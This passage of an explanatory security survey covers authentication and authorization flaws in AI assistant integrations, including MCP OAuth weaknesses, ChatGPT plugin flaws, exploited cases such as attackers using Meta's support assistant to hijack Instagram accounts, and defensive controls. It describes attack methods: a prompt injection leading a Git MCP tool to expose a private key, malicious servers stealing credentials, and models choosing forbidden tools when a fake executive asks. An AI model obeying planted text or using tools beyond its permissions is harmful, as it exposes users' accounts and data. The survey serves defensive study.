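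Yaniv Balmas, Salt Security's head of research, said of MCP that "it changed who gets to take part in the OAuth flow". The three follow-on weaknesses support this view. None is specific to assistants, but a service that approves every client by hand gives a stranger fewer chances to exploit them. EconoTimes notes that the announcement reported no exploitation. The announcement gave no names and few technical details, so outsiders cannot check the findings or tell how many other services the team examined.

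Remembered approvals had already created a vulnerability in FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. Microsoft's Entra ID does not support dynamic registration, so a FastMCP server could register assistants itself and then send the user to Entra ID for the second login. GitHub's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) describes how this setup exposed accounts through remembered approvals, a risk that the protocol's security guidance warns about. If an earlier approval was on record, a single click on an attacker's link could complete the login.

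A consent page on the MCP server should prevent this, but the server also has to check that the browser returning from the outside login is the one that gave consent. According to GCVE, a FastMCP server did not check this. An attacker's link could therefore take the victim straight through a GitHub login and send the resulting code to the attacker's client. The finder demonstrated this only with GitHub, but other login providers used the same flawed code.

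Salt Security recommends that operators restrict registration to known clients, match return addresses exactly, and tie each approval to the client that requested it. The last measure would have addressed the reused consent at one of the three services. The protocol's move away from open registration should also help, although Dhamsania (2026) cautions in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up.

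### The same mistakes in ChatGPT's first plugins

Plugins for assistants had OAuth flaws before MCP existed. In the summer of 2023, Salt Security examined ChatGPT plugins, which let users work with outside services such as GitHub and Google Drive. Salt Security (2024) described three kinds of flaw the following March, after the companies had fixed them. None depended on open registration.

One flaw was in ChatGPT itself. To install a plugin, a user approved it on the plugin's website and returned to ChatGPT with a code. An attacker could send the user a link containing a code for a malicious plugin, tied to the attacker's credentials. According to SecurityWeek, ChatGPT then installed the plugin without asking the user to confirm. The plugin could receive what the user typed, including passwords or confidential text. The standard protection against this attack is a state value tied to the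 user's session.

Luo (2025) describes related attacks, which link an account to the wrong user, on 24 major platforms that connect outside services. The platforms included smart-home systems, voice assistants, workflow tools and plugins for language models. The problem therefore seems to come from account linking in general.

Salt Security's most direct finding concerned PluginLab, a framework that companies used to build ChatGPT plugins. During installation, PluginLab issued a code that represented the user but did not properly check who was requesting it. An attacker could put another member's identifier in the request and receive a code for that person. One affected plugin, AskTheCode, connected ChatGPT to GitHub, so the attacker could access the victim's code repositories. SecurityWeek reports that the victim did not have to click on anything.

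This resembles the ServiceNow case, in which an email address was enough to impersonate an employee. A correct return address, a random state value and PKCE help deliver a code to the right client, but they could not have prevented PluginLab's mistake, because its server created a code for the wrong person. None of Zhou and colleagues' nine flaw types exactly matches this mistake.

The third flaw was much closer to those on MCP servers. Several plugins did not check the return address, so an attacker could send a user a link and collect the resulting code. Salt Security demonstrated this on a plugin called Charts by Kesem AI. Three years later, 28 of the 119 MCP servers did not check the address strictly, and 15 of those accepted a completely different domain. The other 13 had narrower gaps, such as accepting a nonexistent address on the right site.

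Salt Security found no evidence that anyone had exploited the ChatGPT flaws. The company sells API security products, so its research also serves as advertising. But its account is specific, and the companies involved fixed the problems it reported.

### When the server is the attacker

Zhou and colleagues assumed that the MCP server was honest and the attacker was outside. A flaw in the official MCP Python SDK, disclosed in September 2026, let a malicious server steal login credentials from the client. Many developers use this SDK to build MCP programs.

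During discovery, the MCP server specifies which authorization server the client should use. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that affected versions of the SDK did not always check this information. A malicious server could send the user to the real login page of a service they trusted, but have the client exchange the authorization code at an address the attacker controlled. The user would see nothing unusual, and the client would send the attacker the code, the PKCE secret and its own client secret.

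PKCE did not prevent the attack, because the client sent the attacker the secret that proves it started the login. The attacker could then send the stolen credentials to the real service and receive a token with whatever access the application had. Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, carried out the full exchange in a test. The stolen client secret would also keep working until someone changed it.

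The severity score is 6.5 when a user has to approve the login and 7.5 for the parts of the kit that let programs log in by themselves. A client is affected only if it connects to remote servers, uses the kit's own OAuth functions, and connects to a server that somebody else controls while holding credentials for a real service. The last condition is normal for an assistant that lets users add servers.

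The weakness was public before it was fixed. Belt's *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, which seems to date from early 2026, described the same kind of attack. Anthropic agreed the analysis was correct but closed the report as a duplicate because developers were already discussing the issue publicly. There was no patch at the time. The protocol's July 28 rules then prohibited clients from using one authorization server's credentials at another, and the repaired versions of the kit appeared 41 days later, on September 7.

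Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* describes account takeovers and other attacks by malicious servers on many other popular clients, including Gemini-CLI, VS Code and Windsurf. The research led to four CVEs. A user who chooses an MCP server is therefore also trusting it not to misdirect the login, unless the client checks for this.

In the repaired Python kit, the client works out which authorization server it expects before it fetches the login details, and rejects details that name a different one. But for programs that log in without a person, the developer also has to specify the expected server with the `issuer=` setting. The maintainers warn that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=" in these programs. Version 1.30.0 issues a warning when the setting is missing, but Python hides that type of warning by default.

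## Surveys of plugins and servers: how common missing checks are

The login tests covered only servers that have a login. Many plugins have no login or check callers only some of the time. Since 2024, research teams have tried to count them by searching a plugin store, the public internet and published source code. Their headline figures range from about 17% to 92%, largely because the teams counted different things.

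### The ChatGPT plugin store

OpenAI opened a store for ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. *Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system* (Ren, 2024) explains that users had no direct contact with a plugin's server. ChatGPT chose a plugin that suited the request, sent the details to the developer's server and passed on the answer. A developer could easily assume that only ChatGPT could call the server.

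Yan, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, checked whether outsiders could call the plugins too. They collected the 1,038 plugins available in the store. Each had a manifest, a configuration file that specified for ChatGPT what the plugin did, where to send requests and what login it needed. The researchers worked out each manifest's likely address from the link to the plugin's legal documents, and were able to read 368 manifests. They used these to send requests from outside ChatGPT and got a clear result for 332 plugins, of which 173 returned valid data.

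The 368 plugins had readable manifests, which mostly exposed addresses and settings. Yan and colleagues overstate this finding when they describe the plugins as exposing developer credentials such as keys and tokens. OpenAI required developers to put the manifest at a standard address on their website, although it also prohibited them from showing users some of the contents. In eight cases, a token from the manifest was enough to get data out of the plugin.

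Of the 173 plugins with broken access control, 141 had no login of their own, so they accepted requests from anyone. For a plugin that reports the weather, this may do little harm beyond letting outsiders use the service for free. The other 32 are clearer failures because they declared some form of authentication, but the researchers still got in. They make up almost a third of the 104 tested plugins that declared authentication.

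The team could test only plugins whose manifests it could read, so the 173 plugins, 17% of the store, are a minimum. They are 52% of the plugins tested, but the share across the whole store may be lower if developers who hid their manifests were also more careful about access. One company, MixerBox, accounted for 18 of the 173, so its habits visibly affected the result.

OpenAI acknowledged the report but told the researchers that the problems were outside its scope. On April 9, 2024, the store's last day, the researchers repeated their requests, and 111 of the 173 plugins still answered. Some of the others may have been shut down rather than fixed. The researchers also found 417 of the store's plugins republished as GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT that developers publish in a newer store, and 41 of these still answered requests from outside.

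### Servers that anyone on the internet can call

Before testing logins, Zhou and colleagues surveyed how remote MCP servers authenticate their callers. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. A script sent the protocol's opening handshake to each and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found only one that was not an MCP server.

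Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) had no authentication. Another 2,312 (29%) used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

The researchers then examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations and did not seem to contain anything sensitive. One served a company's customer database and let anyone search more than 5,000 records, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and left out authentication by mistake. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-61510.

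Zhou and colleagues do not say how many open servers they examined, so this discovery does not show what share of open servers hold similar data. Nobody has measured that share, but if it were 1%, about 32 servers would hold such data.

The scan missed servers behind firewalls and on private networks, as well as some behind content delivery networks, which pass on traffic for other websites. It also counted some services more than once. The team examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers closely and discarded 387 as duplicates, such as several copies of one service. The 40.55% figure could be too high or too low if duplicates are more or less common among open servers than among the rest. Another 32 of the 1,118 servers required no authentication, although they advertised an OAuth login.

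In a newer study, *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) ran four scans in July 2026, confirmed 640 live servers and tested 414 of them. Of those tested, 91.8% lacked OAuth, but this figure includes servers that use a fixed token or key. Zhou and colleagues' share would rise to about 70% by the same measure.

Padilla also left out servers that answered the opening handshake with an authentication error, which excluded many of the better-protected ones. Only one scan recorded whether servers let anyone call their tools without a credential, and 106 of 464 (23%) did. That is probably the more useful number, though the same exclusion affects it.

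Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Only 9 of the 41 that Padilla rated as critical disappeared. Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run operating-system commands without authentication, but did not run harmful commands to confirm how much each tool allowed. A server with such a tool may be valuable to an attacker even if it holds no data, because control of the machine is useful in itself.

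The most recent count comes from a blog post, *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), which reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication, based on data from the server directory AllMCPs. This is higher than Zhou and colleagues' figure, but a directory and an internet scan cover different servers, so the difference is weak evidence of a change since May.

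### Missing checks in source code

A live server can require a token to connect and still let every caller use every tool. Huang and colleagues looked for this kind of fault in the source code of 6,137 MCP server projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They judged 2,846 (46.4%) insecure because a tool call could run without authorization or under someone else's authorization.

The analyser, MCPAuthChecker, first finds the code that runs when a tool is called. This is hard because developers connect tool names to code in many ways, and some servers build the list of tools only when they start. The analyser then follows the function calls from that code until it reaches a sensitive operation, such as running a system command, changing a file or contacting another service. Along the way, it records any authorization checks, when they happen and whether they depend on the caller.

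In the payroll example, the analyser would trace the payslip tool's code from the incoming call to the request that fetches the record. A check in the tool for changing bank details would not count, because a payslip request never passes through it. If the analyser finds a check but cannot determine whether it applies to every call, the researchers run the server on their own machine and call the tool. If the call succeeds, the existing authorization was enough to let it through.

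The results fall into four classes.

| Class | What the server does | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Enforces authorization correctly on each call | 2,554 |
| No check | Runs calls without any authorization | 1,279 |
| Check cached once | Checks once, for example at startup, and reuses the stored result | 242 |
| Partial check at run time | Checks while running, but relies on results held in memory or checks only some calls | 1,639 |

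The three insecure classes add up to 3,160 servers, and all four add up to 5,714. Neither total matches the headline figure of 2,846 out of 6,137, and Huang and colleagues do not explain why. The reason may be that the analyser classified about 5,400 servers, since the percentages they print beside these counts make sense only with roughly that total. Subtracting the 2,554 secure servers from 5,400 gives the headline's 2,846.

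If this is right, some servers appear in more than one insecure class, perhaps because their tools fail in different ways. The total of 6,137 includes about 737 servers that received no classification. Without them, the insecure share would be about 53%, and the share with no check at all would be about 24%.

The paper's counts do not support the claim in its abstract that most MCP servers keep an authorization after the first login and reuse it for any caller. The two classes that could fit this description contain at most 1,881 servers, well under half.

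The analyser's recall for authorization was 92.3% in Python projects and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript ones, so it missed 8% to 10% of the authorization it should have found. Each miss could make a protected server look unprotected, which would inflate the insecure share. False positives, at rates of 4% to 5%, have the opposite effect. These figures measure how well the analyser recognizes authorization in code. Huang and colleagues do not report how often its final classification of a server is correct.

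The main limitation is that source code does not show who can reach a server or what it is connected to. A server without checks may be safe on a laptop where only the owner's assistant can call it. Most of the projects were also obscure. About 85% had 50 or fewer stars on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like. However, the analyser rated 65% of the classified servers with more than 1,000 stars insecure, compared with 52% of those with 50 or fewer, though the popular group contained only about 66 servers.

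Huang and colleagues also examined 87 popular MCP-related projects for more serious faults. In eight of them (9%), authentication problems could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Other people had already reported two of these, and a third project had already released a fix. The 9% is far below the 65% because it counts only cases where an attacker could take over a machine, not every missing or inadequate check.

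### Tools that reach too many files

Even a user who approves each tool call may allow more than they intended. An assistant usually starts a local MCP server as a separate program with the same file access as the user. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an attacker influences the file name in an approved call. The user sees a harmless-looking tool, but the server can open any file the user can.

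Let Reach(t) be the file operations that an attacker can make tool t perform by choosing its inputs, and let B(t) be the operations that the tool's description and setup justify. The tool is unsafe when Reach(t) contains something outside B(t). The overlap rule would not catch this, because the user may read all of their own files and so may the server. One could add the tool's purpose as a third limit:

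P(u) ∩ S ∩ B(t)

The researchers found an example in Anthropic's own MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to files. One tool added files to a project but also accepted files from outside the project folder, and another displayed recent changes. An attacker who planted text for the model to read could therefore get it to add a private key and then display it (CVE-2026-27735). The user's permissions allowed every step, so this is closer to the planted letter in the payroll example than to an employee reading a colleague's payslip. A check on the file's location would still have stopped it.

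To see how common such faults are, Huang, Tang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries, but could install, start and classify only 4,806. In 787 of these (16.4%), the tools handled files although the server's main purpose was something else. This is only a rough sign of a fault, as the researchers acknowledge, because a server that stores notes, for example, has a good reason to write files.

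The researchers confirmed 150 cases by running the tools. To count as confirmed, an attack had to work without a sandbox and fail inside one, and normal use had to work inside the sandbox. In most cases, the researchers planted a fake credential and checked whether the tool returned it. Dividing 150 by the number of servers would not give a meaningful rate, because the 150 are individual tools and the researchers selected candidates in advance. They relied partly on a language model to decide which files each tool should reach, and did not measure how often those decisions were right.

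Checks on individual tools can also fail when the tools are used together. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that blocks a list of dangerous commands and runs any others, and another tool that writes files. An attacker can write a blocked command to a file and then run the file. The researchers' analyser produced 27,123 reports of unsafe tools and combinations across 10,121 servers. They tested 150 and confirmed 124. They warn that the reports do not measure how common vulnerabilities are. Many of the reports concern unsafe commands and files, not missing permission checks.

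### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

Three of these surveys found missing checks in 17% of store plugins, 41% of live servers and 46% of code projects. The average of these figures, about a third, does not describe any real group of plugins because the surveys count different things. If 500 people copy a demonstration server onto the public internet, it can count 500 times in a scan but only once in a survey of code. A project that 500 companies run behind their firewalls also counts once in the code survey, but the scan misses it entirely.

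| Survey | What it counts | What counts as a failure | A failure that may harm nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Plugins in a store | The plugin answers requests from outside ChatGPT | A weather plugin with no login |
| Zhou and colleagues | Addresses on the public internet | The server has no authentication | A demonstration with invented data |
| Huang and colleagues | Published code projects | A call can run without authorization tied to its caller | A server that only its owner can reach |
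| Padilla | Live servers that answered a scan | The server lacks OAuth | A server with a well-guarded secret key |

Padilla found that 23% of servers in one scan let anyone call their tools, and the code survey implies that about 24% of classified projects have no check. These figures may agree only by chance, because many of those projects may never have run anywhere except on a developer's laptop.

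Missing checks also differ greatly in what they expose. If a server offers only public weather data, a permission check would change nothing, because every user is already entitled to everything the server's account can reach (in the overlap rule, P(u) covers all of S). The customer database had the same fault as the demonstration servers around it, but it exposed 5,000 people's contact details.

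Automated security scores do not solve this problem. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July 2026 study in which existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, signals the study found unreliable. Schipper's own scanner, run on the same ecosystem, puts 63% of servers in its lowest-risk band.

The servers that matter most may be missing from all these samples. A company's payroll assistant, for example, would normally run unpublished code on a private network and would not appear in any store. Zhou and colleagues found the customer database only because its owner had put an internal server on the public internet by mistake.

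## Attacks observed on deployed systems

Surveys count missing checks but do not show whether anyone has exploited them. Many of the flaws described so far, including ServiceNow's, have no publicly reported attacks. Attackers have exploited, or at least looked for, several others. The evidence ranges from two short scans of the agent platform PraisonAI to Meta's admission that outsiders got into Instagram accounts through its support assistant.

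### PraisonAI was scanned, not broken into

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running groups of AI agents, shipped with an older server program that had authentication switched off in its code. With authentication off, the login check approved every caller, so anyone who could reach the server could list its agents or start the workflow the operator had set up. The flaw, CVE-2026-44338, has a severity score of 7.3.

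The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers tried to exploit the flaw within four hours of its disclosure. The original observation, in Clark's (2026) post *CVE-2026-44338*, came from sensors that the security company Sysdig runs at several cloud providers to measure how quickly attacks follow an advisory.

GitHub published the PraisonAI advisory at 13:56 UTC on May 11, 2026. A scanner requested PraisonAI's list of agents without a credential 3 hours and 44 minutes later, on a machine Sysdig was monitoring. The scanner made two passes, each of about 70 requests in roughly 50 seconds. The first began at 17:32 and looked for common weaknesses. The second, eight minutes later, looked for AI agent software and MCP servers and included the request for the agent list.

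The scanner never tried to start the workflow, and Clark reports no victims. Clark thinks it was making a list of vulnerable machines for another tool to attack later. That is plausible, but the scanner identified itself as a CVE detector, as a researcher's tool might.

The server ignored the text of the caller's message and always ran the operator's workflow, so a stranger could start the workflow but not change it. An attacker could have run up the operator's bill with a model provider by starting it repeatedly. If the agents could write files or send messages, each run would have repeated those actions.

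Clark links the speed of the scan to AI tools that help attackers turn a software fix into a working attack within minutes. PraisonAI is a weak example, because the advisory named the unprotected functions and one simple request could test for the flaw. Still, administrators had very little time, and according to Clark, the newest version in the main Python package index was still vulnerable when the advisory came out.

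### Langflow is in the US catalogue

Langflow is a tool for building AI agents and workflows. Before version 1.3.0, anyone who could send requests to its code validation function could make it run their code without logging in (CVE-2025-3248). *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2025) describes the flaw as code injection with a severity of 9.8, while CISA's catalogue lists it as missing authentication. Both descriptions fit, because requiring a login would have blocked outsiders but still let account holders exploit the function.

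CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on May 5, 2025, and set May 26 as the deadline for dealing with it, according to GCVE. The official record at MITRE includes CISA's assessment that exploitation is "active" and that attackers can automate it. This is much firmer evidence of exploitation than a scan. The catalogue entry lists ransomware use as unknown and does not describe what the attackers did. It also does not give the date of the first attack, so there is no interval to compare with PraisonAI's.

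Less than a year later, Langflow had another flaw, CVE-2026-33017, that also combined missing authentication with code injection. Recorded Future's *March 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) lists it among the flaws that attackers exploited that month. Clark mentions a recent Langflow flaw as one of several that attackers exploited within hours of disclosure.

### The nginx-ui attacks lack public details

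Administrators use nginx-ui to manage the nginx web server from a browser. Its developers added an MCP server so that an assistant could change the settings too. The MCP connection used two web addresses. Researchers at Pluto Security found that the address that received tool calls did not require authentication, although the one that opened a channel for replies did (CVE-2026-33032).

The second address checked a list of permitted network locations, but the list was empty by default, and the software allowed everyone when the list was empty. Seven of the twelve tools behind it could make changes. One wrote a new settings file and immediately reloaded nginx, so an attacker could redirect a website's traffic with a single call.

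The flaw has a severity of 9.8. Pluto Security says an attacker needs no credentials, but its description of the attack leaves this unclear. The attacker first opens the reply channel with a secret and receives a session identifier, then uses that identifier to call the tools. If the server requires a live session, a stranger would first need the secret or somebody else's identifier. Kovacs, in *Exploited Vulnerability Exposes Nginx Servers to Hacking*, mentions a separate nginx-ui flaw that let strangers download backups, which might be one way to get the secret.

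There is little evidence of attacks. Recorded Future, which sells information about security threats, includes the flaw in its list for March 2026 but publishes no victims, dates or methods. Kovacs found no public information about the nature of the attacks. Rapid7 (2026) bases its warning on Recorded Future's report, and Pluto Security cites the same report along with an April 13 listing by another company, VulnCheck, so there may be fewer independent observations than warnings.

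In its assessment, reproduced by GCVE (2026), CISA recorded only a public demonstration of the attack. As with the Jenkins flaws, CISA made that assessment very early, 39 minutes after the CVE entry appeared. A June 2026 copy of the record had the same assessment and no sign that CISA had added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

The time from disclosure to the first attempt is uncertain as well. The fixed version came out on March 15, the maintainer's advisory on March 28, and the CVE entry on March 30. If Recorded Future has the right month, attackers either started within about three days of the advisory or started before it, perhaps after reading the published fix. Pluto Security found 2,689 nginx-ui instances on the public internet but did not report how many were vulnerable.

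### Attackers took Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant

In 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method that circulated on Telegram. The attacker connected through a network address near the account owner's home town, requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. The attacker then asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used the code to set a new password.

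Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, confirms that the system did not check whether the email address in a password reset request matched the one on the account. Since a password reset is another way to prove ownership of an account, this was an authentication bypass. The attackers could log in as the owner unless the account had two-factor authentication.

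Meta wrote in its letter that the assistant "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path", whereas press reports mostly described hackers tricking a chatbot. Meta has an interest in protecting its AI product's reputation, but its explanation fits the video, in which a plain request was enough. A more suspicious model might have refused some attackers, but it could not have recognized the rightful owner from the conversation alone. A correct check in the code would have blocked the reset however persuasive the request was.

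No disclosure came before these attacks. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) dates the possible abuse from April 17 to May 31, when Meta discovered it, a window of about 44 days. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a 404 Media report, based on Telegram messages, that the method was several months old. Meta had announced the assistant only in March.

The attackers put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have taken short account names worth more than half a million dollars in total. According to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Meta's filing in Maine lists 20,225 affected people. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count for that state an upper bound, because the real owners may have made some of the logins.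 The 20,225 figure is probably an upper bound for the same reason.

Meta switched off the assistant and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it found the problem. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that hijackings continued for a day after Meta declared the flaw fixed. In its letter of June 5, Meta still described repairing the email check as work to be done before the assistant returned. A week later, it notified users that the bug was fixed.

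Of the four flaws, this one has the best evidence of harm, because Meta, which ran the system, admitted the harm to state authorities. Meta's notices give no CVE number, and CISA's catalogue covers only flaws that have one, so a count of attacks on assistants based on the catalogue would miss this case.

### Salesloft Drift and the use of valid tokens

In 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where companies keep records about their clients, and Drift stored the tokens for those connections. With these tokens, the attackers did not need a flaw in the services whose data they took.

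Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* gives the company's account of the theft. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code and added a guest user. They then broke into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud service and stole customers' tokens.

From August 8 to at least August 18, the attackers used the tokens to export data from Salesforce, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers counted records of several types, downloaded large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

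The attackers sent Salesforce valid tokens with requests that Drift had permission to make. Salesforce accepted the attackers as Drift, which is impersonation in a broad sense, but Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. A permission check like the one missing from triggerBuild would not have stopped the attackers, because Drift was entitled to the data. The security failure was at Salesloft, where the attackers obtained the tokens.

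Foulger (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* that the valid tokens made the theft resemble the normal work of a connected program. Even so, Larsen and colleagues list some clues: unfamiliar program names in the requests, and connections through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The attackers deleted the jobs they had used to run their queries, but the logs survived.

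One victim was the internet company Cloudflare, from which the attackers stole the text of customers' support cases. Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that they took the data on August 17 and that Salesloft and Salesforce alerted Cloudflare on August 23. The two companies had revoked Drift's tokens on August 20.

Salesloft initially said the campaign affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. But on August 28, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

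### Who is in a position to notice

| Case | Missing check | First known attempt | What attackers did | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI | Login for the agent server | 3 hours 44 minutes after the advisory | Scanned for the flaw | Sysdig, from its own sensors |
| Langflow | Login before running code | No date in CISA's catalogue | No details in CISA's catalogue | CISA |
| nginx-ui | Login for tool calls | March 2026, day not published | Not published | Recorded Future |
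| Meta's assistant | Match between email address and account | About 44 days before Meta discovered the flaw | Reset passwords and took over accounts | Meta |
| Salesloft Drift | None at Salesforce | August 8, 2025, with tokens already stolen | Exported customer data | Google |

PraisonAI is the only case with a precise interval between disclosure and first attempt, and that interval measures only how long the scanner took to reach one company's sensors. It could have reached other servers sooner. The cases are better evidence of intent than of timing. People who deface accounts or search stolen files for passwords are clearly not doing research, though the purpose of the PraisonAI scan is open to interpretation.

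Attackers who pass for legitimate users are much harder to count. Clark warns that a stranger's successful request looks the same as a legitimate one in PraisonAI's application logs, and recommends looking for attacks in network traffic. Operators can also check their model provider's bills for unexplained use. At Salesforce, the requests were made under Drift's name, so investigators had to look for behaviour that was unusual for Drift. A smaller theft at a normal pace from an ordinary network address might have gone unnoticed.

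None of these cases involves an employee like Alice reading a colleague's records through an assistant. That kind of authorization bypass happens inside a company, where sensors on the public internet cannot detect it, so the shortage of reports is poor evidence that authorization bypasses are rare.

Many of the reports also come from companies with the same commercial interest as AppOmni. Clark's post, for example, ends by recommending runtime security, which Sysdig sells. These companies have the sensors and the customers, so they are often the only ones able to see an attack. Sysdig published the times of the requests and the scanner's network address, so other operators can search their own logs for that address. Recorded Future reserves its full reports for customers, and outsiders cannot check the claim about nginx-ui from its public list.

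## Which controls stop which bypass, and how they have been tested

Drift's customers needed tokens that were harder to steal or gave access to less data. The email check missing from Meta's assistant would not have helped them. The table shows what each main control stops and what it does not stop.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity at account linking | A stranger linking to a user's account | A thief who can supply the proof |
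| Separate secret for each customer | One leaked secret working at every customer | Theft of one customer's own secret |
| Rejection of replayed logins | Reuse of a copied login statement | A copy that the attacker uses first |
| PKCE enforced by the server | A thief redeeming an intercepted code | A login that the attacker started |
| Restricted client registration | A stranger's program collecting codes | A flaw in an approved program |
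| Permission check on every tool call | A known user reaching someone else's data | A caller with a false identity |
| Identity taken from the session | A name or number in the text deciding who is asking | A stolen session |
| Tokens valid for one service | A token for one plugin working at another | Misuse at the right service |
| Narrow plugin accounts | Actions that no user needs | Access to other users' records |

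### Controls against a false identity

Most evidence for the login controls comes from flaws in systems that lacked them. Fixing such a flaw shows that a control blocks one known route, but not how many attackers would find another.

On MCP servers, restricted registration and strict checks on return addresses probably matter more than PKCE, which would not have prevented the account takeovers that Zhou and colleagues described.

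A separate secret for each customer would have confined the ServiceNow flaw to customers whose secret had leaked. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, goes further and advises against shared secrets for agents. Instead, each agent would prove that it holds a private key without sending the key. A vendor could still ship the same private key to every customer.

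Private keys can also protect access tokens. The client signs each request with its key, and the token works only with that key. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) ran eight fixed checks of this method using DPoP, an OAuth extension. The test service accepted the valid request and refused the other seven, including one with a stolen token but no key. DPoP would have helped Drift's customers only if the attackers had not also stolen the keys.

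### One tool call through a sound design

Suppose the payroll company replaces its single key with a token for each user. Alice logs in with a password and a code from her phone, then asks for her March payslip. The host attaches her token to the model's call.

The plugin checks the token and then checks whether Alice may see this record. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, write that context can inform such a decision "without itself granting authority". An employee number from the model is this kind of context. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns against treating proof of the user's identity as permission for a tool's action.

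The plugin now needs the payslip from the payroll system. The protocol forbids it from forwarding Alice's token, and a company key would hide who is asking. *AI Identity* (2026) describes another OAuth extension, token exchange, which avoids both problems. The plugin would send the authorization server its own credential together with Alice's token. The server would return a new token that names Alice in the "sub" (subject) field and the plugin in the "act" (actor) field. The server can also limit the new token to the payroll system, using an extension called resource indicators.

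The payroll system can now apply the overlap rule itself, because it can identify both the person whose rights it must check and the plugin that is acting. Even if the plugin's developer forgot a permission check, the payroll system would not release Bob's payslip. It could also log both names.

| Wrong request | Where the design refuses it |
|---|---|
| A stranger types "I am Bob" | At the host, which has no login session for Bob |
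| A program presents Alice's calendar token | At the plugin, which checks the audience |
| Alice's call contains Bob's employee number | At the plugin, and again at the payroll system |
| Alice's software calls a hidden administrator's tool | At the plugin, which checks every call |
| The plugin tries to change a record with a read-only token | At the payroll system |
| A planted letter changes Alice's bank details | Nowhere, if her token covers that change |

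Sources disagree about how much token exchange records. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different protocol, states that the new token has no record of the original authorization chain. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, describes a token that identifies both the user and the agent and clearly links them. The accounts probably differ because token exchange covers both delegation and impersonation, as *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes. An authorization server can therefore issue a token that names only the user, so a company that also wants a record of the agent has to configure its server to include it.

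The design also works only if the payroll system accepts tokens from an authorization server that knows Alice, which requires an agreement in advance if two companies are involved. An older system may accept only a fixed key, which leaves the plugin's own check as the only barrier. The design is even harder to apply to chains of agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that OAuth's designers never meant it to handle agents that delegate to other agents. The OIDC-A proposal would forbid each delegator in such a chain from passing on more rights than it has.

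### Permissions in the prompt and permissions in code

Developers sometimes write permissions into the model's instructions. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this with a proxy that removes forbidden tools from the tool list before the model sees it. The test used 200 tasks designed to get a model to use a tool outside its role. In one, a person claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to issue a refund.

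Without guidance, three models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of the tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others, the rate fell to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Qwen 2.5 7B. With the proxy, the rate was zero because the models were not offered the forbidden tools. The proxy also checks each call before passing it on, in case the model names a tool that was not on its list.

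The prompt may work better than these rates suggest, because the main test forced the models to pick a tool. Uppala also gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy and allowed them to call no tool. With only the prompt to restrain them, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of these cases, but Llama made none in only 13%. An operator would have to test each model to know how well the prompt restrains it.

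The proxy controls access to tools, not records. It would stop Alice from using an administrator's tool but would let her use the payslip tool with Bob's number. *AC4A* (2026) argues for attaching permissions to resources instead, though its evidence consists of case studies on applications such as Outlook Calendar and Expedia.

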